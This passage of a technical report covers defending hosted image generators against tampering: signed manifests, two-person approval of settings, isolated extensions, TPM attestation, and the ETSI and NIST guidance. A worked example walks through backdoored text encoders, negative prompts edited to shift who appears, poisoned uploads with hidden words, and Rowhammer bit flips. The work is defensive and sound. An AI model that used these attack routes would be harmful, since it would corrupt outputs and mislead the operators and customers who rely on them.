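An operator can prevent many unauthorized changes by keeping the generator off the public internet and requiring a login. These measures would have made the server harder to reach for the mining campaign that Censys found. They don't protect against stolen passwords or a malicious extension that the owner installs.

Alt and colleagues also suggest limiting how many prompts each user can send. In the attack on shared caches, reconstructing one stranger's prompt took a median of 4,385 requests, so an attacker limited to 500 a day would need nearly nine days. By then, the system might have deleted the cached entry. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish in half a day, so the operator has to limit new accounts as well.

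Customers should be able to request pictures but not change shared settings. The server program needs its own restricted account, which can read models, settings and code but write only to folders for pictures and temporary files. A separate account verifies and installs updates. An attacker exploiting a flaw like the one in ComfyUI-Easy-Use then couldn't overwrite an extension's code, because the server program wouldn't have permission to change it.

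Maruseac describes users who verify a model once and then move it to immutable storage. This prevents the file from changing between the check and when the server loads it. But immutable storage doesn't determine which folder the server reads, so an intruder who can edit the startup options or the workflow may point the server to a different model.

Oliveira and Fiser recommend keeping models in encrypted storage, separate from container images, and retaining old versions for recovery. They also want registries to require a login from the start, even in test environments. Encryption protects a model on a stolen disk, but does little against an intruder who controls the running server, since the server has to decrypt the model to use it. Their advice to watch for odd confidence scores suits classifiers better than image generators, which don't normally produce them.

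### Changing settings safely

Operators usually change settings more often than weights, so they can't simply lock the settings. They can require a second person to approve each change, but people can bypass that review, as someone did at xAI to edit Grok's prompt. It is safer for the server to reject any settings file that lacks the reviewer's signature.

The reviewer can't always predict a change's effect by reading it, as Park and colleagues' fairness instruction showed. The reviewer should therefore generate pictures before and after the change, using the same set of prompts and the same starting noise, and compare who appears in them.

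A log should record who changed what and when, along with the values the server used for each request, which may differ from those in the configuration file. The log belongs on another machine, where the server can add entries but not delete them, because intruders may erase local records, as the ComfyUI miners did.

### Isolating extensions and users

Running ComfyUI in a container protects other software on the machine, but it doesn't protect the model from extensions, because they run inside the same program. An extension could change the text encoder's output in memory after every file has passed its check.

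The safest choice is to install only extensions that someone has reviewed, build them into a signed container image and block installation while the server runs. NVIDIA signs the models and container images in its catalogue, and customers can check the signatures with standard tools. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections would have stopped the ComfyUI miners' fake node from downloading its malware again. An extension that the operator doesn't fully trust can run in a separate virtual machine and receive only the data it needs.

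Customers who upload their own models need at least as much separation, since researchers twice got from a container to Replicate's shared queue.

These recommendations are based on known break-ins and how the software works. A search found no study that measured how much limiting access, reviewing settings or isolating extensions reduces tampering with image generators.

### Proving what software a machine started

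An intruder with full control of a server can replace the signature-checking program with one that always reports success. Hardware attestation lets another machine detect this replacement. It commonly uses a small security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM).

As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash, h, to the chip. The chip keeps a running value, r, and updates it:

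r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to this record but can't set r to a value it chooses, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence of what started before it.

To check the server, another machine sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with r, which prevents an intruder from reusing an old answer. The other machine then compares r with the value the approved software should produce. If they match, it can release a key the server needs to decrypt its model.

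A basic setup may measure only the software that starts the operating system. For an image generator, the operator also has to measure the container image, the model's manifest and the signed settings. An edited negative prompt would then change the measurement r, and the server wouldn't get its key. Ordinary software updates would change r too, so the operator has to keep the list of expected values up to date.

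Attestation checks what the machine loaded, so it doesn't detect later changes in memory. It also doesn't detect a backdoor in an approved model, because that model produces the expected value. A search found no published test of attestation on an image service, so its cost and practical value there are unknown.

### What official guidance requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is the closest thing to a full set of rules. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet its "shall" provisions, while its "should" provisions are recommendations.

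| What ETSI asks for | Wording |
|---|---|
| Developers publish hashes of the model components they share | Shall |
| Developers and operators identify suitable measures to secure access to models, data and interfaces | Shall |
| Developers and operators repeat evaluations on released models they plan to use | Shall |
| Developers and operators address the risks of new or changed settings | Shall |
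| Operators log system and user actions | Shall |
| Developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration | Should |
| Operators make sure they can restore a known good state | Should |

The standard isn't law. The Estonian standards body's entry for the national version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier through a contract.

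ETSI's wording on configuration seems too weak for image generators. A system prompt can affect every picture a service makes, yet ETSI only recommends a specific log of changes to it, although its general requirement to log system actions might cover some of them. Repeating evaluations, as ETSI requires, is sensible but won't reliably find a rare trigger.

The German guide by Alt and colleagues contains only recommendations. In it, "should" marks a measure that the agency behind the guide strongly advises, and "can" marks an optional one. The guide is more specific than ETSI on one important point. It recommends protecting the integrity of scripts and pre-processing components as well as the model. These components include a language model that rewrites prompts.

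In the United States, the main catalogue of security controls is NIST's SP 800-53. Federal agencies generally have to apply it, while private companies use it by choice or under a contract. NIST says these controls provide a common base for AI systems and that organisations can adapt them. It has been preparing such adaptations, called overlays, and its January 2026 outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists a planned volume on adapting and using generative AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name on 20 October 2026, as an executive order required.

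NIST also released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) describes the profile as voluntary but notes that regulators might use it as a benchmark. CISA worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on guidelines for secure AI development, which are also advisory. The guidelines are one of the foundations of the ETSI standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

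### A worked example

Suppose a small company sells pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a rented server with one GPU. A language model rewrites each prompt, and customers can upload a portrait, which the generator restyles through IP-Adapter. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. This company does no training, so customers' uploads can't alter the model's weights through later fine-tuning.

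| What the server holds | Who can change it | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the encoder, denoiser, decoder, IP-Adapter and rewriting model | Update account | Safetensors, signed manifest, read-only storage |
| `model_index.json` and scheduler settings | Update account | Same manifest and storage |
| System prompt, prompt template, negative prompt, default guidance scale and steps | Two administrators acting together | Test pictures, reviewer's signature, log on another machine |
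| Server program, extensions and startup options | Update account | Signed container image, no installation while running |
| Uploaded portraits | Customers | Temporary folder, cleaning before use |
| Loaded weights | Server program | GPU that no other customer shares, error correction, hourly checksum |

The server verifies the manifests at each start and stops if a file doesn't match. Attestation lets a second machine confirm that the server is running the approved checking program.

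An intruder breaks in through the web interface and tries to replace the text encoder with one that has a backdoor. The attempt fails because the server's account can't write to the model storage. If the intruder steals the storage administrator's password, they can replace the file, but the server won't load it at the next start because its hash doesn't match the manifest. Pointing `model_index.json` at another encoder fails for the same reason. If the supplier put the backdoor in before the company signed the model, every check passes. The company's best chance of finding the backdoor was to compare the encoder with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 release before signing.

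If an attacker with one administrator's password adds "old person" to the negative prompt, the server rejects the configuration file because the second administrator hasn't signed it, and the log records the attempt. If the attacker persuades the second administrator that the change is harmless and gets the signature, test pictures may still reveal the change because people look younger, provided that the test prompts include people. An attacker who gains control of the running program can bypass the file and change the negative prompt in memory. The attacker could then also falsify any log that program writes, so the company would have to compare its pictures with those from a clean server.

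Signatures, read-only storage and attestation don't stop a poisoned input image, because it changes no file or setting on the server. For example, a customer might download a portrait on which someone has written "African" in nearly black letters on a black border, then upload it. The company could crop plain borders and search brightened copies of uploads for writing, but an attacker could put the word somewhere else.

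Alt and colleagues suggest transformations such as JPEG compression to weaken manipulated inputs. Compression might not remove the faint logo that Sun and colleagues hid in pictures. JPEG stores the average brightness of each eight-by-eight-pixel block in steps, and each step is two levels with the standard's example settings. The logo raises brightness by two levels, so wherever it fills a whole block, it moves the average by one step and survives. There is better evidence for repainting the background, though it comes from different image editors.

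A bit in the loaded denoiser can flip hours after startup, when the signature check and attestation have already passed, and the file on disk will still be correct. Kiribuchi and colleagues include Rowhammer, an attack that causes such flips, among 11 main types of attack on AI systems. They found it missing from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and matched it only to model theft in NIST's taxonomy. A company that plans its defences from those two lists could therefore overlook faults that change a model's output.

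Using a GPU that no other customer shares removes the most direct route for a Rowhammer attack on its memory, and error correction repairs most accidental bit flips. The hourly checksum should catch the rest if it reads the weights in GPU memory. At the speed the BridgeHammer researchers reported, the check would take about 0.5% of each hour, but a tampered model could run for up to an hour before the next check. If the checksum fails, the company should restart the whole machine rather than just reload the model, because the operating system may have kept a corrupted copy of the file in main memory.
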